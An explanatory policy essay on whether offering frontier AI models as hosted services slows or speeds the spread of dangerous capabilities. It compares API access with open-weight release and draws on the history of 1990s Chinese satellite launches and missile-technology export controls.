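# Does offering frontier AI as a hosted service slow or speed proliferation?

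## How hosting could slow or speed proliferation

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Most of the strongest ones reach the public as hosted services, meaning the developer runs the model on its own machines and customers use it over the internet without receiving a copy. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous or strategic capability to more actors. Frontier models now have such capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, so it matters whether hosting slows or speeds their spread.

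There are decent reasons to expect hosting either to slow proliferation or to speed it. A firm or government that can rent a capability has less reason to build its own. But renting also gives it the capability almost immediately, and it can use the model's answers to help train a competing model. Governments have faced versions of this problem before with commercial rocket launches, spyware that its makers operated for clients, and rented computer chips.

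### What the customer gets and what the provider keeps

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and the model's design can run the model. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) put the file for a leading model at probably several terabytes. Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

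A customer of a hosted model never receives that file. The customer's software sends a request, usually text, through an application programming interface (API), the channel between the customer's computers and the provider's. The provider's machines run the model on the request and send back only the answer. The provider keeps the weights, the code that runs them, and the log of who asked for what, and it can turn off a customer's account.

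OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering its GPT-3 language models through an API instead of releasing them for download. Sales would help pay for its research. The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have benefited from a download. OpenAI could also respond to misuse of the API, whereas it could not adjust access to a model after releasing it.

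If a developer publishes a model's weights instead of only hosting it, anyone can run the resulting open-weight model without permission, retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the developer can no longer do with downloaded copies: monitor use, set rate limits, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from the websites that distribute it is a real barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined person will find a copy that somebody else kept. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for military purposes anyway, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that legal terms give little practical security once the weights are public.

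Open weights also have substantial benefits, and restricting them would mean losing some of these. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a language that vendors neglect, and study it in ways that an API does not allow.

The line between hosting a model and releasing its weights can blur. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model by supplying extra training data, without giving them the weights. Companies such as Fireworks and Together also host open-weight models that others made. A customer whom Fireworks refuses can download the same model, so a provider controls access only if it is the sole holder of the weights. It must also keep them secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, though research suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the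 best-resourced attackers.

### Use and possession

Proliferation may mean that more actors can use a capability for as long as a provider allows, or that more actors possess it, meaning they can run or make it on their own. Much of the disagreement about hosting comes from confusing the two.

Suppose a mid-sized country's government has set aside money to train a model that can find flaws in software. A foreign company then offers a hosted model that does the job, so the government subscribes and cancels its own project. The sale gives one more actor use of the capability now, but it also means that one fewer actor will possess it in two years than if the project had continued.

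Whether use or possession of a model matters more depends on the danger. A week of use is enough for a criminal gang that wants to break into one bank, and closing the gang's account afterward does not recover the stolen money. A state that wants to count on a capability during a war needs to possess the model, because it would lose access to one hosted by a foreign company.

### How hosting could slow the spread

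The government in the example stopped building its own model because it no longer needed to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few buyers will pay that for something they can rent. But most customers could never have built a model, so any slowing effect is limited to the handful of wealthy states and firms that would otherwise have done so.

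A provider can also refuse customers or uses. When GPT-3 was new, OpenAI limited access to approved customers and reviewed each proposed application before it went live, including who its end users were and how open-ended it was. How well refusal works depends on how well the provider knows who is really asking, which is why identity checks come up often in this debate.

Once a customer has access, the provider sees every request and can set quotas, look for unusual patterns and close the accounts of people who break the rules. Toner describes the American companies' record at catching misuse as mixed. She points to a persistent trade-off in which tighter filters also flag legitimate customers, who then have trouble doing normal business.

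Last, a provider can withdraw the model, or one of its abilities, after release. Toby Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this to the "Collingridge dilemma", the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects on the world, they can no longer reverse them. A developer who hosts a model and misjudges its dangers can still correct the mistake, at least for future use.

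### How hosting could speed it

OpenAI's remark about who could benefit from a download also suggests how hosting can speed proliferation. Without the API, a small company in 2020 would have had no way to use GPT-3. Hosting spread its use to people who could neither train such a model nor afford the machines to run one, and that was part of its purpose. OpenAI reported tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme alone. If a capability is harmful in the hands of people with no technical resources, a hosted service can give it to them faster than a release of the weights would, provided that they get past the refusals.

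A hosted model's outputs can spread its capabilities, because a developer can collect them and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. The results depend partly on how many outputs the developer can collect and how much computing power it has for the training, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), and the new model may not inherit the original's safeguards. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot be used to steal a whole model, but that it lets a rival speed up or skip some phases of developing its own, mostly by supplying training data.

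A customer can gain just as much by asking the model for help. A hosted model that writes and debugs software will do so for an engineer building a competing model or a missile guidance system, unless the provider spots the project and stops it. Toner says the algorithmic secrets of AI companies, such as the design of a model, the order of the training steps, or a bit of practical know-how, often fit into a few sentences. A customer could easily get advice that short through an API. In a log, it would look much like ordinary programming help, so this is probably the hardest of the channels to measure, and nobody seems to have measured it well.

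Hosting could still speed proliferation, because a customer who fears being cut off has a reason to build a model or move to an open-weight one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says one benefit of open weights is that they give users a dependable base that providers cannot change or retire. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for owning AI over renting it, citing Switzerland, where a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

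Much of hosting's safety advantage over release comes from the provider's power to cut customers off, but each visible use of that power gives other customers a reason to stop relying on hosting.

### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) made the first full case for hosting in *Structured Access*. At the time, people who worried about publishing AI research mostly asked which information to share and which to withhold. Shevlane thought this should not be the central question.

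His argument starts from the fact that a model is both information, a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that does work on the right computer. Holding back part of the information does not separate good uses from bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs its makers at Microsoft found often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code that it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the chatbot unless they found a substitute for the code online, and then they could use it for anything. Information is also a poor means of control because the giver cannot take it back and the receiver can pass it on.

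Shevlane proposed letting people use a model as a tool without giving them the information behind it. This requires controls on who may use the model and for what, and controls that stop users from getting around those limits by modifying or reproducing the model. Without the second set, the first is worthless, because a user with the weights can retrain the model to do what the developer had ruled out. He reviewed methods for protecting models that run on the user's own computer, such as encrypting the weights, and judged that protecting them would be difficult. With a hosted model, the user has no copy to modify. He did foresee that people would train new models on a hosted model's outputs, and suggested query quotas as one defence.

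He also addressed the main objection, that structured access gives power to AI companies, which have products to sell and answer to nobody for their decisions about access. He replied that governments or independent bodies can set the rules for access, as they do for shops that sell alcohol. He also argued that publishing a model spreads power less than people assume, because it lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives them no say in how anybody else uses it. He compared this to handing out handcuffs to everyone, which would not spread the power to make arrests. Even when a model is published, the powerful may gain the most from it.

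The second part of the reply is better. The first part moves power from the company to a government, which may satisfy that government's own citizens, who can vote, but doesn't help customers abroad. For them, state supervision means that two parties can cut off the service, which gives them more reason to build their own.

### Compared with what?

Whether hosting slows proliferation depends on what would have happened otherwise. The developer might have released the model's weights openly, which is the alternative hosting's defenders usually have in mind, or not released the model at all. When Shevlane was writing, many of the most capable models of the previous year had not been shared. A fair test compares who gains what, and when, under hosting and under each alternative.

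| | No release | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | The developer's staff | Customers, from the first day, while the provider allows it | Anyone who can run it or find a host for it, for good |
| Who possesses it | The developer | The developer | Everyone who downloads it |
| What rivals get towards building their own | Whatever leaks or appears in publications | Also the model's answers and its help with engineering | The model itself, to study and build on |
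| What the developer can undo | Nearly everything | Future access, though not what customers have already made or learned | Almost nothing |

Hosting slows proliferation by almost every measure compared with releasing open weights. Compared with no release, it clearly speeds the spread of use, but it could either speed or slow the spread of possession, because some would-be builders remain customers while others build sooner with help from the model's answers. Whether people see hosting as slowing or speeding proliferation therefore depends on whether they think the developer would otherwise have published the weights or kept the model internal.

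### What a refusal buys

Suppose a provider launches a hosted model with a dangerous capability, and an equally capable open-weight model appears *S* months later. If the provider turns away a customer *t* months after launch, the refusal delays that customer's access to the capability by at most *S* − *t* months, because the customer can download the open-weight model once it appears. If *S* is six, for example, refusing a customer on launch day delays access by at most six months, and refusing one five months after launch delays it by at most one. The delay is shorter if another provider accepts the customer, or if the customer gets access through a reseller that hides its identity.

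The "at most" depends on two assumptions. The first is that the customer can run the downloaded model or find a host that will, which is not trivial for a very large model. The second is that the open-weight model is as good as the hosted one at the relevant skill, which is harder to establish than it looks.

Estimates of *S* vary a lot. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months on a general capability index for the best open-weight models released in the first five months of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between each major open-weight release and the first public proprietary model with the same score, and got roughly two to six months for several flagship models. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. He adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores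 earlier with private models, which would make the true gap in capability longer.

The gap between open-weight and closed models looks wider for hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, on short security tasks, and it did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

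Estimates of the lag also depend on who measures it. AISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on its short tasks, while CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed it about eight months behind on a broader set of tests. *How far behind are open models?* may explain part of the difference. It compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure. But it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on the hacking tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so a customer who wanted the newest hacking skills would have waited longer than 95 days.

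All these figures describe the past, so a provider deciding on an application today does not know its *S*. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the big jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Hosting may also change *S*. If rivals train on a hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation, an equivalent open-weight model arrives sooner than if the developer had kept the model private. Suppose, for illustration, that it would take ten months without the service and seven with it. The provider could then deny one customer the skill for up to seven months, but everyone would get the skill three months earlier because of the service. People outside the companies cannot tell how large this effect is. Toner says that public information leaves unclear how much distillation has contributed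 to Chinese AI development.

Even a limited delay in proliferation can be useful. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner observes that once somebody has reached a given level of AI performance, the cost of reaching it again falls fast. Nuclear controls, by contrast, could rely on enriched uranium staying scarce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* draws the same contrast in arguing that nonproliferation controls on AI are very costly. Toner would treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a few months in which defenders know what is coming and can patch systems or stockpile medical supplies.

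She distinguishes this from a contest at the frontier, where *S* means something different. A terrorist group that needs one fixed skill gets it after *S* months, and the refusal then has no further effect. A state that wants to match the best models is chasing a moving target. If it has to rely on open weights, it stays about *S* months behind for as long as the refusals and the gap both last.

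## American satellites on Chinese rockets, 1988–1999

A commercial rocket launch works much like a hosted model. The customer hands over a satellite, and the launch company puts it in orbit on a rocket the customer never owns. In the 1990s American companies bought this service from China, and the US government worried that military technology would leak in the process. Some know-how did leak, but mostly where the safeguards did not apply.

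### Why American satellites flew from China

In the 1980s the US government planned to launch nearly all satellites on the space shuttle, and it cut its orders for Atlas and Titan rockets. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, most government programmes wanted ordinary rockets again, but American factories could no longer supply enough of them. Lewis Franklin, a retired missile intelligence specialist, describes this in a chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), a Stanford critique of the congressional inquiry into the Chinese launches. He writes that American launches came to cost two to four times as much as Russian or Chinese ones, and that some Asian consortia that bought American satellites asked for a Chinese launch.

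The Reagan administration agreed to let China launch American-made satellites, and in December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement to protect the technology. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sells Long March launches, launched its first foreign satellite in April 1990. A separate trade agreement capped China's foreign launches at nine through 1994 to protect Western rocket companies from its low prices.

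The military worry was that anything that made a Long March rocket more reliable might also make a Chinese missile more reliable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003), China derived the first Long March rockets from ballistic missiles, and several later ones used its CSS-4 intercontinental missile as their booster. China already had both rockets and missiles, so the risk was that it would get better missiles.

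### Guarding the satellite

The safeguards mostly protected the satellite. Under the 1988 agreement, renewed in 1993, the United States kept complete control of the satellite while it was in China, and China promised not to seek unauthorised information. Chinese engineers could receive only "form, fit and function" data, the mechanical and electrical details needed to attach the satellite to the rocket. Each satellite maker had to write a technology control plan, keep equipment and documents locked and sealed, and have trained Americans control access day and night. Department of Defense monitors watched the site and sat in on technical meetings, and the satellite maker paid for the monitoring.

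The Cox Committee, a House of Representatives panel under Christopher Cox that published its findings in May 1999, collected the monitors' reports of how this worked. One window may have stayed unsecured for 21 days. Somebody left a laptop containing pictures of a satellite in a hotel room. One monitor tested the guards by breaking into the building where technicians prepared the satellite, and he got as far as tapping the security supervisor on the shoulder. In 1992 the commander of the launch site stopped another monitor from watching Chinese technicians who were working just below a Swedish company's satellite.

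According to the committee, seeing or photographing a satellite would only confirm what was already public, but two hours of unrestricted access would yield valuable new information, and after 24 hours there would be almost nothing left to learn. The committee found no witness to confirm that controlled technology had passed to China through these lapses, but it added that such transfers are hard to prove, so the lack of a witness did not mean that none had happened. China's rebuttal, *A Story With a Beginning, But No End* (1999), emphasized the lack of evidence. Franklin accepted that Chinese workers probably picked up some technical information while mating satellites to rockets, but he doubted that an agent could take a satellite's covers off without dropping, denting or marking something.

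### Apstar 2

The better-documented transfers happened in meetings and reports after failed launches. In December 1992 a Long March 2E exploded about 48 seconds after liftoff with Optus B2, a satellite that Hughes had built for an Australian company. Hughes's chief technologist, Al Wittmann, concluded that the fairing, the shell that shields the satellite on its way through the atmosphere, had collapsed and crushed it.

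Hughes's licence barred it from giving China any technical help that might improve the Long March. Hughes suggested changes to the rocket's fairing anyway, and later said that a Pentagon monitor had cleared each disclosure. The monitor told the Cox Committee that he doubted he had, and in any case he had no authority to widen a State Department licence.

The Chinese side did not want the advice at first, because blaming the rocket would have frightened insurers and the rocket's designer had publicly denied that it was at fault. Hughes had recommended reinforcing the fairing's structure, but China's engineers added rivets instead. Another Hughes satellite, Optus B3, reached orbit on the modified rocket in August 1994, but Apstar 2 exploded about 50 seconds after launch in January 1995. Wittmann could see from photographs of the debris that China had changed the fairing, but not enough.

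This time Hughes investigated for about five months with seven specialist teams. One team went to Beijing to work with engineers from the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology on coupled loads analysis, which combines a grid-point model of the satellite with a model of the rocket to calculate the stresses they put on each other in flight. Hughes found the Chinese analysis deficient. Defense Department reviewers later thought it reasonable to infer that Hughes had passed on enough know-how to correct it.

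Another team calculated how strong the rivets along the fairing's seam needed to be. Hughes concluded that strong winds at altitude had torn the fairing open. It gave China a list of weak points, including the rivets, the split in the nose cap, the vents and the clamp that held the satellite.

No American monitor attended any of this. Since 1992 the government had been moving parts of satellite licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and for nearly three years Commerce licences did not require monitors, according to the overview of the committee's report that CBS News published. Rockets had stayed under State's control, but a Commerce official assumed that the fairing was part of the satellite, so he approved the release of Hughes's findings without asking State or Defense. He later called this a mistake.

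China then strengthened the fairing, improved its loads analysis and set stricter wind limits for launches. These changes addressed Hughes's recommendations, and the Long March 2E flew successfully in November and December 1995. State Department reviewers wrote in 1998 that the investigation had "served as a tutorial for the Chinese".

### Intelsat 708

On February 15, 1996, a Long March 3B tipped over before clearing the launch tower and hit a hillside 22 seconds into its flight. The crash destroyed a nearby village and the satellite on board, Intelsat 708, which Space Systems/Loral had built. China reported six deaths, and other accounts put the number at about 100. Within two weeks, Great Wall blamed the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that tracks the rocket's orientation. It thought a wire had broken in the unit's inner frame.

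Insurers had paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese launch failures. They would not cover the next launch, which was to carry another Hughes satellite, until outsiders had reviewed China's findings. Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to chair the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired experts from other companies. They met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing in April and May 1996.

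The contents of this transfer are unusually clear because the review panel recorded what it told China in a report of about 200 pages. According to the Cox Committee, the panel saw that China's explanation did not account for all the telemetry, the measurements the rocket sent back during flight. The panel named two other possible locations for the fault, the unit's "follow-up frame" and its feedback path, and recommended testing both, along with the one China had identified. It also advised stricter quality control, tougher environmental tests and more backup components.

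A Loral engineer faxed a draft to Great Wall on May 7 and the final version on May 10. China's engineers had ruled out the follow-up frame during the Beijing meetings, but they began testing it around May 20. In September Great Wall announced that the fault was in the frame. Bad joints between gold and aluminium in an amplifier had caused it.

Loral had no licence for the review, and its export-control staff told the panel so at the first meeting. Eleven days earlier, an outside member of Loral's security committee had recommended that the company send any report to the State Department before China saw it, but nobody told Lim. The Pentagon learned of the review when one of its analysts read about it in the trade paper *Space News*.

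### How much it helped China

The Cox Committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved its report unanimously (USC US-China Institute, *Cox Report, 1999*). The committee concluded that Hughes and Loral had given China missile design information and know-how without the required licences, and that this had made Chinese rockets more reliable and could do the same for future missiles. It also wanted the United States to build more launch capacity of its own.

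The agencies that had examined the Loral review before them did not agree on how much harm it had done:

| Reviewer | Date | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | June 1996 | No proliferation concerns |
| Defense Department | August 1996 | Potential for moderate harm; the review very likely led China to the true fault |
| State Department | March 1997 | Could significantly improve the production and reliability of the guidance system |
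| Defense Technology Security Administration | May 1997 | A serious export violation, likely to make rockets and missiles more reliable |
| Interagency team | July 1998 | China may have found the fault sooner; the greatest concern was its exposure to Western diagnostic methods |

The reviewers disagreed partly because they asked different questions. The CIA considered only ballistic missiles and only the panel's preliminary report. The interagency team thought China was unlikely to choose the Long March 3B's guidance system for its future intercontinental missiles, whereas the Cox Committee judged that China could adapt it for a mobile one.

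John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, accepted in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that the unlicensed investigations had transferred technology. He said a rumour that the crash had compromised American encryption was unfounded. He also pointed out, in remarks quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999), that the committee had found possible gains only in the reliability of the rockets and missiles, not in their range, payload or accuracy.

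Franklin went further, arguing that a fairing shaped for a large satellite is of little use on the simple missiles China was likely to build, and that a guidance unit on a mobile missile has to survive rougher handling and harder acceleration than one on a space rocket. He also thought some Chinese engineers must have noticed the mismatch with the telemetry themselves. He accepted the interagency team's view that the panel's report may have brought the discovery forward, but he did not think more reliable Chinese rockets were a bad outcome, since they mostly carried American-built satellites.

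China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. One would expect such a record if American help had improved the launches, but three expensive failures would also have made any launch company more careful. Loral denied that its review had led to any of the improvements. But according to the Congressional Research Service, one of its executives, Henry Stackpole, had said in 1997 that the Chinese companies used foreign know-how to improve their rockets and launch procedures.

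The interagency judgement seems the best supported. China would probably have found the bad joints eventually, because insurers were refusing to cover launches without a convincing explanation of the failure, but it might have lost another rocket first. For missiles, the diagnostic methods probably mattered more than the particular repair, and nobody has shown how much China's missile engineers used them.

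Loral settled a civil case with the government in 2002, agreeing to a $20 million fine. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled theirs for $32 million in early 2003.

### Advice as a "defense service"

The US government pursued Hughes and Loral because the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control American military exports, also cover "defense services". The 1992 edition, which the Cox Committee reprinted, defined a defense service as helping or training foreigners in the design, engineering, production, repair, modification or use of a defence article, in the United States or abroad. Rockets and their specially designed parts were defence articles. Helping China work out why its own rocket had crashed therefore required a licence, even though the companies sent no rocket parts.

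The State Department held that a defense service could consist entirely of public information. Its officials used the example of an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article, which anybody may give to a foreigner. But an experienced engineer who provides the same article during a specific technical discussion may need a licence, because using it to steer the discussion conveys expertise. In its export briefing, Loral wrongly told members of the review panel that they could discuss anything in the public domain.

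The rule fits what happened in the Intelsat review, although it sounds excessive. Loral protested in 1998 that the panel had performed no tests and given China no test data. That may be true, but the most useful things the panel gave China were a judgement that China's explanation did not fit the telemetry and two suggestions of where else to look. A control on hardware and blueprints would have covered neither. Even questions can help, and Loral seems to have known this. A week before Lim took the chair, Loral had offered licence terms to the State Department for two later launches, under which its staff would neither comment nor ask questions during a failure analysis.

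The launches differ from hosted AI in the direction that knowledge moved. China owned the rocket but lacked some of the skill needed to diagnose its faults, and it learned from its customers, the satellite makers. A hosted AI provider has both the model and the expertise, and the fear is that these will pass to the customer.

In both cases, though, know-how can leak through the support that comes with a service. An Air Force handbook warned monitors that the chance of technology transfer was highest after an accident, when both sides want explanations and ask technical questions. Satellite makers had a strong reason to answer, because their next satellite might fly on the same rocket. An AI company's engineers have a similar reason to help a large customer whose system keeps failing. If they give that help in a meeting, the provider's log of API requests won't include it, as it would include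 engineering advice from the model.

### Back to the munitions list

Before the Cox Committee had finished, Congress used a provision in the defence authorisation act for 1999 to return commercial satellites to the State Department's munitions list from March 15, 1999. It held no hearings on the provision. Companies now needed a separate licence to take part in any launch failure investigation and had to pay for Defense Department monitors. The Heritage Foundation's *Proceed With Caution in Approving Satellite Exports to China* defended State Department licensing combined with Defense Department monitoring as a way to ensure that officials weighed commercial interests against security.

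Franklin thought the new regime was far too broad. The controls were a response to events in China, but the State Department also required licences for satellite exports to France and Canada. He expected the number of licences to rise from a few dozen a year to perhaps thousands. Universities that worked with foreigners on research satellites had to register as munitions contractors, and Stanford withdrew from an international project rather than register. He predicted that European and Asian companies would soon take business from American ones, because no ally had adopted the same rules.

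He was right that foreign companies would see an opening. European manufacturers began to offer "ITAR-free" satellites, built without American parts that would have made them subject to American export rules. American makers lost market share in the following decade, though it is hard to say how much of the loss the rules caused, because satellite orders also slumped after 2000.

The controls hurt China's launch business for a while. The Congressional Research Service reported in October 2003 that China had launched no commercial satellites since 2000, and that the United States had banned satellite exports to China since September 2001 over missile proliferation. But in 2005 a Long March launched Apstar 6, a satellite from the French company Alcatel that the United States could not block because it contained no parts controlled under U.S. arms-export rules (ITAR).

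Congress partly reversed itself in the defence act for 2013, which let the president take commercial satellites off the munitions list. In 2014 new rules moved most of them back to the Commerce Department. The ban on exporting them to China, or sending them there for launch, stayed in place.

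## Launch services as a substitute for national rockets

The American satellite makers went to China because there were too few rockets at home. Most countries have no rockets of their own, so they must buy launches or learn to build launchers. The United States has usually preferred that they buy, because a country that can put a satellite into orbit has most of what it needs to build a long-range missile. If renting a capability removes the reason to build it, countries that could buy launches should have been less likely to develop their own rockets.

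### A launcher is nearly a missile

Space launchers and ballistic missiles both use rocket stages to carry a payload above the atmosphere, and they need similar engines, casings and guidance. *Emerging National Space Launch Programs* (Chow, 1993), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Pentagon, described launchers as ballistic missiles that fire into space.

Space launchers and ballistic missiles differ mostly at the end of the flight. The Office of Technology Assessment (1995), which advised the US Congress, noted that a launcher can miss its orbit by 10 kilometres without much harm, but a missile that lands that far from its target has probably failed. A warhead also has to survive re-entry. But a country can develop and test much of a missile under cover of a space programme, so the office advised assuming that any country with launchers could develop missiles. India, for example,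 built the first stage of its Agni missile, first tested in 1989, from the SLV-3 rocket that had launched a satellite in 1980.

Chow considered whether inspectors could keep space launch work separate from missile work, as they try to do for civil and military nuclear work. A country would open its rocket factories and launch sites to inspection and promise not to test missiles beyond, say, 300 kilometres. He thought this would fail, because engineers could keep improving guidance, propulsion and structures in the space programme. Once the country stopped complying, it might need only months to field a longer-range missile. Iraq took seven months to get its 600-kilometre Al-Husayn from a first flight test to heavy use against Iran.

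### What the missile regime controls

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) began in 1987 as an informal arrangement among seven industrial countries and now has 35 members. Members follow common guidelines, but each government decides its own export licences (MTCR handbook, 2017).

The strictest rules apply to "Category I" items. These include any complete rocket that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, whether it is a missile or a space launcher, along with its stages and the factories that make them. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* set a strong presumption that governments will refuse to export these items, whatever their intended use. Governments may make rare exceptions if the buyer's government gives binding assurances about use. They may not export Category I production facilities "until further notice", and they must examine exports of designs and know-how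 as closely as exports of the equipment.

The guidelines also state that they are "not designed to impede national space programs", provided that those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Almost any launcher could, so this gives little reassurance to a country that wants one. Members have interpreted the rules differently, though. In 1990 France argued that it could export some liquid-fuelled rocket technology, and the United States disagreed.

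Selling a launch avoids most of this, because no stage, drawing or factory changes hands. Some know-how can leak through the support around a launch, as it did in China, but a government can still offer launches to countries that would never get a licence for the rocket. Chow recommended that the established space powers refuse to help new rocket programmes and commit to launching any country's satellites promptly and at a reasonable price.

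### The cost of building

Chow made an economic case, estimating what Brazil would earn or lose by developing launchers. He chose Brazil because its figures were available. For the estimates below, he generously assumed that Brazil would win as large a share of the market as Israel or India, and that its rockets would be as reliable as those of the established launch companies. The sums are in 1992 dollars, with future gains and losses discounted to their value at the time, and they exclude what Brazil had already spent.

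| What Brazil develops | Result |
|---|---|
| Small launchers only | Loss of $50 million |
| Small and larger launchers, with licensed foreign technology | Loss of $250 million |
| Small and larger launchers, without foreign technology | Loss of $850 million |
| Launchers of both sizes and missiles for sale, with foreign technology | Profit of $70 million |
| Launchers of both sizes and missiles for sale, without foreign technology | Loss of $350 million |
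| Small launchers and missiles for sale | Profit of up to $250 million |

Even in the cheapest case, building only small launchers, Brazil would recover just 35 per cent of its future investment. Early American rockets needed an average of 57 flights to reach 75 per cent reliability, and four of India's first seven launches failed. With a similar record, Brazil might have to discount its launches heavily or might find no customers, which would increase its loss from $250 million to $350 million or $450 million.

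Brazil could make a profit only by selling missiles, an awkward result for a study meant to discourage them. Chow argued that this profit depended on the established makers not exporting missiles. If they competed, Brazil would lose money in every case.

He showed only that Brazil would lose money selling launches. A country with many satellites of its own might still save money by building rockets. India apparently did not, at least in the short run. It paid about $50 million for each commercial Western launch of its INSAT-1 communications satellites, according to Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan*. In 1995–96, FlightGlobal reported, India set aside almost half of a $330 million space budget for its new Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV). That share would have paid for about three Western launches, and the GSLV did not fly until 2001.

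Chow also dismissed the other reasons a country might give for wanting its own rocket. A country seeking prestige could build communications satellites, for which it would more easily get foreign help. It also did not need to fear losing access to launches, because rival countries sold them and were unlikely to all refuse at once unless the customer behaved as Iraq had under Saddam Hussein. India, South Korea and Brazil continued to develop rockets after hearing versions of this argument.

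### India

India bought foreign launches for its large communications satellites, which needed a higher orbit than its own rockets could reach. It planned to launch them itself on the GSLV, a rocket whose upper stage would burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. Engines that burn these propellants are called cryogenic because both must be kept extremely cold.

Engineers at the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) thought they would need about 15 years to develop a cryogenic rocket engine, or six years if they imported the technology, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. Japan refused to sell, talks with the United States failed, and the French engine cost too much. In January 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two stages and the technology to make more. ISRO planned to fly its GSLV rocket in 1995–96.

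Other MTCR members regarded the deal as a breach of the guidelines. India was outside the regime, but a 1990 American law allowed sanctions on foreign organisations that traded in controlled technology. In May 1992 the United States barred Glavkosmos and ISRO for two years from licensed American exports, sales to the United States and US government contracts, according to a statement kept by the Federation of American Scientists. S. Chandrashekhar, an ISRO scientist, had feared something like this but said that nobody there would listen to him, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

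Russia inherited the contract with India when the Soviet Union collapsed. In September 1993 it agreed with the United States that it could launch nine geostationary satellites through 2000 and would sell $400 million of goods and services for the International Space Station. Russia then withdrew the technology transfer. India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993) reports that Russia's space chief, Yuri Koptev, told a parliamentary hearing that American goodwill would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India. Frontline put the Indian contract much lower, at $128 million, which makes Russia's choice even easier to understand. Koptev also mentioned that cancelling would remove a possible competitor in the launch business.

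The United States thus used access to the launch market to keep rocket technology from India. But the agreement also required Russia to keep its prices within 7.5 per cent of Western ones, to protect Western launch companies. This weakened the economic case for buying launches instead of building rockets, even though the United States was trying to discourage new rockets.

Under the revised contract, India received seven flight-ready Russian stages and two mock-ups, but lost access to the know-how for making them. The GSLV first flew on 18 April 2001, at least five years late, and only two of its six flights with Russian stages succeeded. The Russian stage caused two of the failures, and India's own boosters caused the other two.

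The Independent reported at the time that Indian scientists vowed to build their own boosters after Russia withdrew. A GSLV with an Indian cryogenic engine failed in April 2010, and another reached orbit on 5 January 2014, more than 20 years after the cancellation. It is hard to say how much of the delay the sanctions caused, because ISRO had closed its first cryogenic project in the 1970s and had also turned down a French offer of engine technology at about a thousandth of the price France asked a decade later. In Frontline's view, India would have had a cryogenic engine much earlier if it had continued that project.

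The denial seems to have slowed India's space rocket more than its missiles. The Wire Science notes that a cryogenic engine makes a poor weapon, because fuelling it takes days and a missile has to be ready at short notice. Washington worried more about the technology that would come with the engine, some of which could have helped with long-range missiles. But India tested the Agni-V, a missile with a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, in April 2012, almost two years before its own cryogenic engine worked.

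### South Korea

The South Korean government first considered a space programme in 1981. Two research institutes told it that demand was too low to make one economical, and in February 1982 President Chun Doo-hwan postponed it until the 1990s, according to Pinkston's *Joining the Asia Space Race*. In this case, economics did persuade a government to wait. South Korea's first satellite reached orbit in 1992 on a European rocket.

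Meanwhile, a 1979 agreement with Washington limited South Korea's missiles to a range of 180 kilometres in return for American technical help, and it also restricted civilian rockets. After years of negotiation, a new agreement in 2001 allowed missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometres and civilian launchers of any range. South Korea joined the MTCR that year. The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, which Congress had set up, had earlier concluded that South Korea wanted membership to gain more independence from Washington, so that it could build missiles able to reach all of North Korea, and to get access to other members' rocket technology.

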